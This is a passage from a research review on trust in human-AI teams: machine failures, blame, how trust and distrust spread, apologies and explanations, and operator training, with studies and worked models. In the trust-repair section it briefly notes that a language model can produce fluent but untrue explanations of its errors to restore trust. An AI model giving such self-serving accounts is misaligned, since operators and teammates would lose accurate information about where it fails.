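| Average in each game | Working robot, game 1 | Working robot, game 2 | Failing robot, game 1 | Failing robot, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (out of 5) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
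| Seconds to answer the robot's call for help | 12 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Times the participant called for help | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

Participants whose robot failed took longer to help it and rated themselves as less trustworthy partners. Both effects were statistically significant but small. The failures had no significant effect on how often participants called for the robot's help, how often they carried boxes with it, or how many boxes they broke. Individual response times varied widely after the failures, so the average probably exaggerates how much a typical participant slowed down.

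The slower help may reflect efficiency rather than ill will. Someone who expects the robot to drop the next box has good reason to finish a light one first, and many participants changed their strategy in that way. Centeio Jorge and colleagues accept that this could explain some of what they measured.

The game had no human teammates, so it can't show whether people treat each other worse after a machine fails. But in a larger team, if one person stops helping the robot with heavy boxes, either the boxes stay in the house or a colleague has to help move them instead. The colleague may see this as shirking, even if the person who stopped was trying not to waste time.

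### When people stop asking and telling

Relations can also weaken without a quarrel, because people who use AI may turn to each other less. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 knowledge workers read descriptions of tasks done with or without AI and rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. They rated themselves less likely to ask after working with AI, especially on brainstorming. Managers' relationships with colleagues were less vulnerable than other workers'. People were more willing to ask for help when they used AI in a shared workspace that colleagues could see than when colleagues couldn't see it.

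These are intentions in imagined situations, and the effect comes from using AI at all, whether or not it makes mistakes. The effect still matters for catching errors, because an analyst who used to ask a colleague whether a figure looked right may now ask the model that produced it. The colleague then loses a chance to spot the error, and the two miss the kind of small cooperation that makes it easier to raise a problem later.

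People may also hide that they used AI. Chow and colleagues cite a finding by the software company Atlassian that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if that colleague disclosed using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of 1,250 interviews with professionals collected by the AI developer Anthropic, argues that AI also makes it harder to judge colleagues from their work. A careful email may no longer show that the sender thought about the matter, so people have less evidence when they decide whom to trust.

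Part of an operator's job is telling teammates what to expect from the machine, but to do that they must admit that they used one. If they say nothing, the machine's errors will look like their own, but if they disclose it, colleagues may respect them less even when the work is good. Requiring everyone to disclose AI use won't necessarily help. *The Fabricated Front* predicts that if such rules ignore who can inspect the work, people will formally comply but continue to conceal what matters.

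Chow's result on visible use suggests that teams would do better to work with the machine where everyone can see the requests and answers. Nobody has to confess to anything, and a colleague can notice a bad answer before it ends up in a report. But Chow and colleagues also warn of pitfalls in making all AI use visible, and a team whose members already distrust each other could easily treat the shared record as surveillance.

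### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over what it did. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can protect the machine at the human's expense. A faulty system can stay in use once everyone agrees that the operator was careless.

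Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement in a machine's decisions by how much the person can change. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the machine or let it continue. In "endpoint action", the person makes the final choice after the machine has done its part. In "involved interaction", the person and the machine work back and forth. For example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver from the start.

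They also list five places where such an arrangement can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An operator's fatigue or bias is a failure of the human, only one of the five. But an operator who has too little time to react, or whose display leaves out important information, may look just as careless to a colleague who sees only the result.

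Blame is harder to assign fairly when the human is more involved. Chiodo and colleagues argue that arrangements that make a decision easier to explain also make it harder to say who was responsible for it. Suppose an analyst writes a report over twenty exchanges with a language model. She can explain how the report developed, but if one figure is wrong, it may be hard to tell whether her instructions or the model's answers introduced the error. If she had only approved a finished report, her signature would make her easy to blame, even though she would know much less about where the figure came from and might have had little chance of finding the error.

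There is still a good case for holding operators responsible. They are often the last people who can prevent harm, and expecting to answer for a result gives them a reason to check it. A machine cannot apologise sincerely, pay for damage or resolve to do better, so excusing the operator may leave the injured colleague with nobody to turn to. Many operators also choose to use the machine and benefit from it. A worker who sends an AI report without reading it to save an hour is not a moral crumple zone, because the worker controlled whether to use AI, read the report and send it.

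The argument from incentives is weaker when checking wouldn't have helped. Participants in Morey and colleagues' nursing study apparently could not reliably tell misleading AI predictions from accurate ones. Threatening such people with blame might make them more anxious without improving their accuracy. It would also give them a reason to hide errors, and the team would then lose the reports it needs to learn where the machine fails.

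Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. These conditions also make a reasonable test of blame. An operator who met them and still let an error through deserves more of it than one whose employer never made them possible. (Some laws now place duties on employers to ensure that operators are competent.)

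The Tempe crash shows why assessments of blame should look beyond the operator. The NTSB blamed her inattention, so she was not just a scapegoat, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision. Her fault does not reduce the company's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

The investigators could reach that judgement because they had second-by-second records of the car and the operator. A team arguing over a bad report or a missed photograph usually has much less evidence. If the team's log of failures also includes what the operator could see and do at the time, the team can at least start by examining the error rather than the person closest to it.

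## How does what an operator says about the machine change teammates' trust?

Some people on a team never use its AI system. For example, the analysts who receive a drone crew's photographs may never exchange a message with the AI pilot, so they depend on the crew to tell them how reliable it is. The National Academies committee judged that trust depends partly on reputation, which people build through official reports and gossip. It thought this social side of trust might matter more as AI systems take on roles of their own, but its model of trust covers only two parties and leaves out how distrust might spread through a larger group.

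### Whose opinion counts

Erengin, Briker and de Jong (2025), in *You, Me, and the AI*, studied how a human teammate's trust in an AI affects a colleague's. In the first study, an online experiment, people with work experience judged the trustworthiness of an AI without a physical body. The second, an observational study, looked at how participants who were given incentives behaved towards an AI with a physical body. In both studies, the teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the colleague's. This relationship disappeared when the colleague saw the teammate as less trustworthy.

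The observational study is weaker evidence of influence, since two people may trust a machine equally just because both saw it work well. But shared experience doesn't readily explain why the relationship disappeared for less trusted teammates, who had presumably seen the same machine. It seems more likely that people take their view of a machine partly from colleagues they trust.

An operator can be right about a machine and still not influence teammates. If the photographer has fallen out with the navigator, he may ignore her accurate warning about two-target messages. He may be more likely to heed the same warning from someone he trusts.

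For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. They concluded that a teammate who seemed trustworthy, whether a person or a machine, could start the spread of either trust or distrust in an AI. Interviews show how people explain their own reactions, but not how large the effect is.

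In a separate laboratory experiment, Duan and colleagues linked pairs of simulated drone crews at different places in the United States. Each crew had two people and an AI, and 40 people took part. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a crew and from one crew to the other. People within a crew formed their opinion of the AI by working with it, while negative word of mouth had more effect between crews.

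Participants also trusted the person spreading the opinion more if that person belonged to their own crew. Rumours about the other crew's AI still influenced them, probably because they had little other information. Forty people is a small sample for this kind of study because members of linked crews influence each other, so their answers are not independent.

Researchers can separate a teammate's influence from shared experience by having an actor express different opinions of the same machine. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) did this with 42 participants, who played a resource allocation game with an AI and a supposed teammate instructed to express high, neutral or low trust. The researchers interpret copying a partner's words as a response to uncertainty, and they examined whether participants began to do it. If they are right, a team's chat messages could give an early sign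 that doubts about a machine are spreading.

### A model of how trust spreads

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) describe this process mathematically in *TIP*, which stands for trust inference and propagation. They drew on the reputation systems of online markets, where a buyer who has never dealt with a seller can learn from other buyers' experience.

The model represents trust as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For each person and machine, it keeps a running total of positive experience, α, and one of negative experience, β. The expected level of trust is:

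trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The ratings that people actually give vary around this value. The starting totals represent whatever the person believed before meeting the machine.

After someone uses the machine directly, both totals grow according to how well it did:

new α = α + s × p

new β = β + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the machine's outputs that were correct. The numbers s and f measure how strongly this person reacts to success and to failure, so someone with a large f loses trust quickly.

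A report from a teammate changes the totals differently. Let R be the trust in the machine that the teammate reports, t the listener's own trust in the machine before hearing this, and T the listener's trust in the teammate. Then:

new α = α + ŝ × T × (R − t), if R is higher than t

new β = β + f̂ × T × (t − R), if R is lower than t

ŝ and f̂ measure how strongly the listener reacts to good and bad reports. A report has more effect when it differs more from what the listener already believed and when the listener trusts the person giving it.

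Suppose a night nurse has never used her hospital's program for flagging patients who are getting worse. She has heard good things about it and starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so her trust is 0.8. The day nurse, who operates the program, says that it has missed an emergency and that her own trust in it is now 0.3. Let f̂ be 10.

If the night nurse trusts the day nurse at 0.9, the report adds 10 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 4.5 to β. Her trust in the program falls to 8 ÷ 14.5, or 0.55. If she trusts the day nurse at only 0.2, the same report adds 1 to β, and her trust falls to 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. The table adds a nurse who has used the program for a long time and has much larger totals:

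| Listener | Trust in the operator | Trust in the program before | Trust in the program after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used the program (α = 8, β = 2) | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Never used the program (α = 8, β = 2) | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Long experience of it (α = 80, β = 20) | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

What an operator says about the machine thus matters most to people who have little experience with it. This fits the finding that word of mouth had more effect between drone crews than within them.

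The model also suggests one reason why distrust might spread more easily than trust. When people start out optimistic about a machine, as Kelly and colleagues' trivia players did, a bad report can differ more from their own view than a good one can. The night nurse starts at 0.8, so a report can be at most 0.2 higher than her own view but up to 0.8 lower. With ŝ also at 10, a report of complete trust from the trusted day nurse would raise the night nurse's trust only to 0.83.

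To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of participants search for threats with two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each participant worked with one randomly chosen drone and had three seconds to judge each of ten locations. Participants then rated their own drone, shared that rating with their partner, and rated the drone their partner had used.

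The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that ignored the partner's reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. The model fitted some participants poorly because their ratings swung up and down.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the full model. Guo and colleagues judged both models on the same ratings they used to fit them, and the full model had six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, while the simpler one had four. The full model would therefore have fitted at least as well as the simpler one even if the reports had no effect. Predicting later sessions from earlier ones would be a harder test. The improvement is still believable, since the partner's rating was the main new information a participant received about the other drone in each session.

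*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes an alternative in which researchers simulate many different individuals and observe what patterns of trust emerge from their interactions. Such simulations assume less about the overall pattern, but researchers usually choose settings that seem plausible, without matching the results to experimental data.

Some of the TIP model's assumptions don't suit a workplace. It assumes that people report their trust truthfully, which was reasonable when pairs shared a bonus. An operator who chose the machine, or who fears that it will replace her, may misreport her trust. In the model, a distrusted operator also still has some effect unless trust in her is zero, whereas Erengin and colleagues found no such link when the operator was distrusted.

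Repeated ratings are another problem for the model. If the day nurse gives the same rating the next day, without any new failure, the model lowers the night nurse's trust from 0.55 to 0.48. People may respond to gossip this way, but it is a bad way to learn about a machine, because the repeated rating adds no new evidence.

Most importantly, the operator in the model passes on only a trust rating. Suppose the day nurse had said that the program missed an emergency in a patient on beta blockers, which can hide a warning sign by slowing the heart. The night nurse could then check patients on these drugs more carefully and keep trusting the program for the others. A trust rating carries no information about the error boundary, so a team that shares only ratings will distrust the program for every patient or for none.

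### Apologies, explanations, promises and warnings

Most research on trust repair concerns what to say after a failure. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise that it won't happen again, and a request for forgiveness. Experiments often combine several of these, which makes it hard to know which one worked.

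In their own experiments, 64 civilians and 65 military participants watched first-person videos, recorded in virtual reality, of a search through two abandoned houses. A small drone flew ahead of the searcher. At the start of each floor, it reported whether it had detected danger and advised the searcher to move carefully or proceed normally. Each house had a different drone, and only one of the two stated how certain it was. Halfway through each house, the drone gave wrong advice. It then expressed regret and explained the error for about half of the participants, and made no comment for the rest.

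Among civilians, trust recovered more after the apology and fell less when the drone had stated its uncertainty along with the wrong advice. Neither effect appeared among military participants, although both groups trusted the drone more overall when it stated its uncertainty.

Kox and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should consider the culture of the organisation that will use a machine. But, as with Kim and colleagues' results, a significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. The results still give armies a good reason not to rely on experiments with students. However, the participants watched a video in safety and didn't search a house themselves.

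Explanations may need time to work. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a simulated robot that followed a programmed route. Some fires needed both the player and the robot. Halfway through, the robot failed to come when the player called, because it was helping someone leave the building, which the player couldn't see. It arrived 30 seconds later. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. All of them rated their trust during the game on a scale from 1 to 10:

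| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups after the refusal, but it recovered almost completely in the group that got the explanation. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at first and weigh the reasons later. Measuring trust only just after the refusal would have missed most of the explanation's effect.

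A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, produced a weaker result. Trust fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. The researchers count it in the explanation's favour that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are nearly the same size. The ratings during the game are better evidence, though each group had only 19 people.

The robot in this game had also made no mistake. There was a good reason for its behaviour, and players learned it from the explanation. There is no such reason when an AI pilot misreads an altitude. An honest explanation would reveal a weakness, which might, and should, reduce trust in some situations.

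The evidence on promises is weaker. Webb and colleagues cite a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment on repeated failures, none of the four fully restored trust, though the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover. A promise is also risky because the next failure breaks it, and it is worth believing only if someone has changed the machine or how the team uses it.

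Kox and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more data could reduce from randomness that no amount of data can remove. A developer who has retrained a drone on pictures of smoke-filled rooms can reasonably promise fewer errors in smoke, but nobody can promise that the drone's predictions will be right in an unpredictable situation.

The best way to repair trust may also depend on what people think caused the failure. Webb and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Sebo and colleagues, an apology helped when people attributed a robot's error to a lack of competence. *Alexa, how can I trust you again?* (Harris, 2023) compared apologies with denials by an AI teammate in written scenarios. When the AI denied doing anything wrong, readers were more likely to see the cause of the failure as lasting. But the study did not support most of Harris's predictions about how such beliefs would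 affect sympathy or the expectation that the AI would improve.

A warning given beforehand has an advantage over all of these because teammates can still do something about the error. Kox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a robot less harshly after a mishap if they had learned in advance that the task was difficult for it. In another, telling people how likely an automated car was to malfunction prevented a temporary loss of trust. In a third, drivers who could see the car's uncertainty spent more time on other things, yet took over faster when they needed to.

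The third result is the most useful of these because it concerns what people did as well as how they felt. Warnings work only if they discriminate, though. A notice on every output that the machine may be wrong tells teammates nothing about which outputs to check. (Training can also set expectations in advance.)

### When the operator speaks for the machine

In the trust repair experiments by Kox, Webb and Harris, the machine gave the apology, explanation or denial. None of the experiments tested whether an apology or explanation from the operator restores a teammate's trust. Even trust repair by the machine has rarely been tested in live teams. Harris tried it in a Wizard of Oz study but had too few participants to reach a conclusion.

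The experiments on advance warnings are closer to an operator's work, since a person can easily give such a warning. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of a chatbot built on a language model. Information people received about the chatbot beforehand affected how trustworthy, empathetic and capable they found it. An operator who introduces a new AI system to colleagues probably has a similar influence. The result also shows a danger, because an introduction can raise trust without improving the machine.

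An operator's words probably affect teammates' trust differently from a machine's, in part because she can offer changes that the machine can't make by itself, such as checking certain outputs by hand or restricting it to tasks it does well. Colleagues may also take her assurance more seriously because she has a reputation to lose. If she vouches for the machine and it fails again, they may stop believing her about other things too.

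Her motives are also harder to judge. She may defend the machine because she chose it, or blame it for her own mistake. If she apologizes for it, the team could take that as an admission of fault and blame her. And if Erengin and colleagues' finding applies to trust repair, an operator whom the team already distrusts can't do much to restore trust by talking.

A direct test would stage the same machine failure for three groups. One group would get an explanation from the machine, another would get the same explanation from the operator, and the third would get none. Researchers should record which outputs teammates check afterwards as well as how much trust they report, because reported trust alone would not distinguish an explanation that reassured teammates from one that deceived them.

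### Enough trust for the task

Researchers often judge trust repair by whether trust returns to its level before the failure. Webb and Hunt propose a different goal, "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust high enough for the team to do its current task. Trust here includes beliefs about a robot's capability, predictability and integrity.

The amount of trust a team needs changes during a mission. People may be content to let a robot search an empty building alone but not to let it choose between watching a target and helping a civilian escape. If trust is too low for the next task, the team can try to raise it, or give a person more control so that less trust is needed. The framework also allows for lowering trust when the robot is becoming less suited to the task.

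This proposal suits emergency teams, which often form at short notice and have no time to rebuild a relationship after a failure. It also spares an operator from needlessly trying to persuade teammates that the AI is better than they think. If the crew doesn't trust the AI pilot to set altitudes near restricted airspace, for example, she can have it propose altitudes there for a person to confirm.

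Payoffs like those in the Marvin game offer one way to put a number on "enough". If accepting a correct output gains g, accepting a wrong one loses l, and doing the work by hand gains nothing, then accepting pays off on average when the chance that the machine is right exceeds:

l ÷ (g + l)

With Marvin's gain of 4 and loss of 16, the limit was 80%. An altitude error that only means trying the photograph again might have a loss of 4, which lowers the limit to 50%. An error that takes the aircraft into restricted airspace might have a loss of 36, which raises it to 90%. A crew that thinks the pilot is right 70% of the time can let it set altitudes in the first case but not in the second.

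But what the crew thinks may be wrong. Suppose a task requires the machine to be right at least 80% of the time:

| How often the machine is right | How often the team thinks it is right | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Leave trust as it is |
| 90% | 60% | Show the team the machine's record |
| 60% | 60% | Leave trust as it is and give the task to a person |
| 60% | 90% | Warn the team, even if nobody has complained |

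The problem in the last row is that the team has more than enough trust to go ahead. Webb and Hunt's framework allows for lowering trust in this case, as long as someone knows how often the machine is right. The framework also has the system estimate people's trust during a mission, from signals such as eye movements or how closely people and robots move together, and adjust the robot's behaviour in response. But a system designed to keep trust above a minimum could do so by reassuring people. Designers would have to base the target level of trust on the machine's actual record, which may be hard to obtain for an unfamiliar robot in an emergency.

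Reassurance can increase trust in a machine even when it is unreliable. In Kox and colleagues' videos, the drone gave one report per floor in a three-storey house, so about a third of its reports in each house were wrong. The apology increased civilians' trust without making the drone more accurate. In a robot navigation experiment by Bai and Chen that Webb and colleagues describe, the explanation that repaired trust best blamed external factors for the failure. If operators and designers choose explanations by how well they restore trust, they will tend to favour ones that draw attention away from the machine's faults. A language model can also write a fluent apology and a plausible explanation for any error, whether or not the explanation is true.

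Some reassurance may be justified, since people can overreact to one failure and abandon a machine that is still useful, as some of the StarCraft players in Druce and colleagues' study did. But teammates need to learn what to do differently. If the photographer tells the navigator only that the AI pilot is usually reliable, the navigator may feel better but will probably trigger the same error with his next two-target message.

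## What training prepares operators for machine errors?

Training could teach a crew about the AI pilot's errors before their first mission, for example that it mixes up two-target messages, so that the navigator doesn't have to trigger the error to learn about it. The crew could also practice recovering from errors before they lose a photograph to one. When Johnson and colleagues published their comparison of three kinds of training in 2021, researchers had rarely tested such training in teams that include a machine.

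### Three ways to train a drone crew

The 60 participants, aged 18 to 33, came from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. They formed 30 crews of two, and ten crews received each kind of training. A hidden experimenter played the AI pilot. Everyone began with half an hour of slides about their role and a 40-minute practice mission in which a researcher guided them through their tasks. They then flew five missions on the same day. The first had no failures, and the other four had two each.

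*Control training* covered the workstation controls, each person's duties and the normal steps for photographing a target. The slides described the pilot as a "synthetic teammate", a computer program with limited language abilities.

*Coordination training* was meant to get people into the habit of sending information before anyone asked for it. The slides showed what information each crew member had and encouraged participants to pass on the essentials. During the practice mission, the pilot set an example by waiting only 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before it sent or requested information about a target. It also followed up sooner if nobody replied. Johnson and colleagues took the idea of using the pilot as an example from the earlier experiment in which the rest of the crew picked up an expert pilot's good habits.

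*Calibration training* was meant to lower participants' expectations of the pilot without making them give up on it. The slides warned that the pilot was still in development, that it was prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and that participants would need to be persistent with it. During the practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and the researcher told participants to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

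The special behaviour ended with the practice mission, so any later difference between the groups had to come from what people had learned. The researchers had made five predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Coordination training helps crews overcome equipment failures | No difference between the groups |
| Coordination training makes crews handle targets more efficiently | Yes, compared with control training |
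| Coordination training makes crews offer more information relative to what they request | Yes, compared with both other groups |
| Calibration training helps crews overcome the pilot's own failures | No improvement |
| Calibration training keeps trust in the pilot steadier | Yes on one questionnaire, no on another |

To test the third prediction, the researchers counted messages and calculated what they call the anticipation ratio:

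anticipation ratio = messages offering information ÷ messages requesting it

A crew that sends 30 offers and 20 requests in a mission has an offer-to-request ratio of 1.5. The ratio rose over the five missions in all three groups as people learned what their teammates needed, but it was higher after coordination training.

Crews with coordination training also overcame more of the pilot's own failures than crews with control training, a result nobody had predicted. Johnson and colleagues think this happened because each kind of failure requires a different response. When the pilot misunderstands an altitude, the crew has to keep sending it, which these crews had already learned to do. When the photographer's link to the pilot fails, someone has to think of sending the message through the navigator. In training, these crews had rehearsed only the usual sequence of messages, so they had no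 practice at finding a new route.

### Did the warning calibrate anyone's trust?

Participants answered questionnaires about trust after the first and fifth missions. One item asked how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they had trusted the pilot. After the fifth mission, crews with calibration training agreed more strongly than either other group, though the difference from the coordination crews was barely statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill. The warning may therefore have changed people's general impression of the pilot without changing what they thought of these specific qualities.

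Trust can also stay steady without being calibrated. Crews that trusted the pilot less after seeing it fail repeatedly may have been right to do so. The researchers measured whether trust changed, but not whether it matched the pilot's record. And it was the coordination crews that overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control group did, even though they reported lower trust at the end than the warned crews.

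Johnson and colleagues point out that only the AI pilot could fly the aircraft, so a crew that distrusted it could either keep trying or abandon the target. Calibrated trust should be more useful to an operator who has a real choice, such as a nurse who can ignore a prediction and examine the patient herself.

The content of the warning probably mattered too. The training told participants that the pilot made mistakes, but not which ones or where its error boundary lay, and the only fault they practised with was a slow reply. Learning to resend a message prepares a crew for a pilot that keeps asking the same question, but not for one that has been hijacked.

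### How far to trust the result

Each group had only ten crews, and each crew faced three failures by the pilot that counted in the analysis. Each group therefore had only 30 chances to overcome such a failure, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change the results. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some effects. The failed predictions are therefore weak evidence that the training had no effect on those outcomes. Calibration training may have helped a little with the pilot's failures, and coordination training may have helped a little with equipment failures.

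For the pilot's failures, the researchers compared coordination training and calibration training with control training, but report no direct comparison between the two. Those two groups did not differ significantly in how efficiently crews handled targets. So the experiment supports coordination training over ordinary instruction, but doesn't show that it is better than a warning.

Each kind of training combined slides with a change in the pilot's behaviour. Johnson and colleagues attribute the benefit of coordination training to entrainment by the pilot, but the slides may also have contributed, since they explicitly told participants to share information. Testing a group that saw the slides but practised with the slower pilot would have separated the effect of the slides from that of the pilot.

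The hidden experimenter followed a script in which the pilot always understood eventually if people kept trying, so persistence may have helped more than it would with a real machine. Unlike some real machines, the pilot never learned from the crew. The session lasted about seven hours, so nobody knows whether the good habits would have lasted through a month of routine missions with a slow pilot.

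A more practical objection to coordination training is that a developer who can program a machine to give information unprompted after 20 seconds during training can usually leave it that way afterwards. Crews would then get the benefit without remembering a lesson. The training makes most sense when crews will work with a machine that can't do this, perhaps because it is an older model that the organisation can't alter, and when a trainer or a better program can stand in for that machine during the sessions.

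Even so, an organisation that already trains its crews in a simulator could try coordination training at almost no extra cost, because the three versions of the training took the same time and differed only in some slides and one practice mission.

### Practising with failures

The evidence for other kinds of training is uneven, partly because each prepares people for something different:

| Method | What it is meant to provide | State of the evidence |
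|---|---|---|
| Practice with staged failures | Ways to recover when the routine breaks down | Tested in all-human teams |
| Swapping roles | An understanding of the machine's job | Tested with a robot, but not as a way to catch its errors |
| Onboarding | Knowledge of which cases the machine gets wrong | Tested on games and classification tasks |
| Selection | People whose temperament suits the work | Proposed |

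In perturbation training, a trainer disrupts the way a team coordinates so that its members have to find another way to do the job. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, which found that perturbation training prepared all-human teams for new conditions much like the equipment failures in the drone experiment. Johnson and colleagues designed coordination training as an alternative, to see what the machine's behaviour alone could teach, and they suggest that later studies combine the two.

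Combining the two kinds of training is promising because perturbation training is supposed to fix the weakness of coordination training. A trainer could cut the photographer's link to the pilot during one practice mission and blank the navigator's screen during another. The crew would learn how to handle those two failures and might also learn the general habit of asking who else has the missing information. Crews in the 22-crew experiment seemed to reuse earlier solutions when a failure recurred, which is some reason for optimism, but the hijacking still forced them to improvise.

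Staged failures also give operators experience with errors, which they rarely get when a machine is reliable. A trainer could use a hospital's old records to show a nurse ten errors in a morning.

But a morning full of errors gives a false impression of how common they are, and the nurse may return to the ward too suspicious of the program. Suppose it errs in 1% of cases. Before the training, she detects 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of its correct outputs, which leaves about nine errors in 1,000 cases. Afterwards, she detects 80% of its errors but overrides 1% of its correct outputs, which leaves about 12, because the extra false overrides outnumber the extra errors she catches. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Trainers can reduce false overrides by including many correct outputs that look doubtful and by telling operators how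 rare errors are in real use.

The opposite problem develops over time. Uber had trained the operator in the Tempe crash to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, but many uneventful trips had probably taught her more strongly that she was seldom needed. Operators who work for months without incident need repeated training, though none of these experiments shows how often.

### Swapping roles with the machine

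In cross-training, team members learn each other's jobs. Researchers have studied it for decades in all-human teams, and Johnson and colleagues list it among the methods worth trying with machines. When a person and a robot cross-train, they repeatedly switch roles so that the person can learn what the robot needs and the robot can learn the person's needs and preferences.

Nikolaidis and Shah found in 2013 that people and robots worked together better after switching roles than when the robot had learned from ordinary rewards for good behaviour. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, cite the work in support of training people and machines together. The study is good evidence that switching roles makes cooperation smoother, but catching a robot's mistakes is a different skill.

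Cross-training, in which crew members swap roles, is the only one of these methods that directly teaches people the manual skill to take over. Neither human in the simulated drone crew can fly the aircraft, but a navigator who spent a mission in the pilot's seat would learn to, if not well. He would also learn how awkward it is to receive a target's limits in three separate messages.

Cross-training, in which operators practice the machine's role, shows them what information the role requires but much less about how the machine fails. For example, a person who takes the place of a machine pilot will understand a message about two targets, even if the machine would not. The machine's errors don't depend on what humans find difficult, so doing its job may even give operators false confidence that it can cope. They still need another way to learn what their particular machine does with the information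 it receives.

### Teaching people where the machine goes wrong

Onboarding tries to teach people directly where a machine fails, before or soon after they start using it. In the StarCraft II experiment by Druce and colleagues, for example, players learned to work around the helper's fault only after an experimenter had taken them through replays with explanations.

A simpler form of onboarding is a written description of the kinds of case a system handles well or badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested such descriptions on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them spot the system's failures and, unlike a general warning, by encouraging them to rely on the system where it did better than they did.

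Given these results, onboarding most directly addresses the problem that calibration training left open. If the drone crew's slides had included a warning that the pilot might apply one target's settings to another, participants could have looked for that error. Trainers can also test onboarding by showing people new cases and seeing whether they know which outputs to check.

Teaching operators where a machine fails has three weaknesses. Someone must already know where it fails, which is difficult with a new system and perhaps impossible with one like the Amidar agent, whose failures in unfamiliar situations followed no simple rule. An update can change where the machine fails, so the team needs new training each time that happens. Operators may also not believe what they learn, as happened with some of the StarCraft players.

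Training people to work with a large language model is even harder. The StarCraft helper had one job, while an office may use the same model to summarise contracts, write code and answer customers, and the point at which it becomes unreliable differs for each task. A general course can explain that such models invent facts, but that is about as general as telling the drone crew that the pilot is prone to mistakes. A team would probably learn more from the model's errors on the team's own tasks. A careful team already keeps a log of errors and workarounds, and a new colleague could work through twenty examples from it on the first day. This suggestion is based on the older experiments, which all used simpler machines.

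### Choosing people instead of training them

Dubrow and Orvis, of the research company Aptima, ask which human qualities make a good teammate for a machine. Their paper reports no experiment. They start from people's tendency to expect machines to behave like humans. In their example, a passenger is in a self-driving car on a windy day, and the truck in the next lane is wavering. A human driver would move away from the truck, but the car stays in the middle of its lane. The passenger assumes the car hasn't noticed the truck and takes over, perhaps steering towards an obstacle that only the car had detected.

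They compare this to a misunderstanding between people from different cultures, and propose some of the same remedies. One is training in perspective taking, which means deliberately working out how a situation looks from the other side. The passenger might ask himself what the car can sense and what its designers told it to do. The other is to select people for traits that training can't easily change:

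- agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience, which may help people accept and understand a machine that doesn't act like a person
- adaptability, tolerance for ambiguity, cognitive flexibility and a general readiness to trust, which may help when an update changes the machine without warning

Some of this is plausible. A conscientious operator is more likely to learn how a system works, and one who tolerates ambiguity may keep using a useful machine when an update makes it confusing for a week. But most of the research on these traits comes from workplaces and teams without machines.

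Other items on the list could make operators worse at catching errors. Dubrow and Orvis expect agreeable people to accept an AI's suggestions without fully understanding how it reached them. They count this as an advantage, but it is overreliance when the suggestion is wrong. A general readiness to trust has the same drawback, because someone who accepts more of a machine's output will accept more of its errors along with more of its correct answers. Operators need to be able to tell the two apart, and an employer that hired for trust and agreeableness could end up with a team that catches few errors.

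Perspective taking may lead people to fill gaps in their understanding of a machine with human motives, as happened with the StarCraft players who thought their helper was scared of big enemies. The exercise is more likely to work if onboarding first teaches trainees what the machine can detect and how it chooses its actions.

Selection is also possible only when the employer can choose who does the job. Most people who handle machine errors at work already had the job when the machine was introduced, so their employer can change only the training, the task or the machine.

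### What European law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act gives employers a legal duty to address "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge that people need to make informed decisions about AI systems. The duty applies to providers, which develop the systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them at work. It took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the law firm Cooley.

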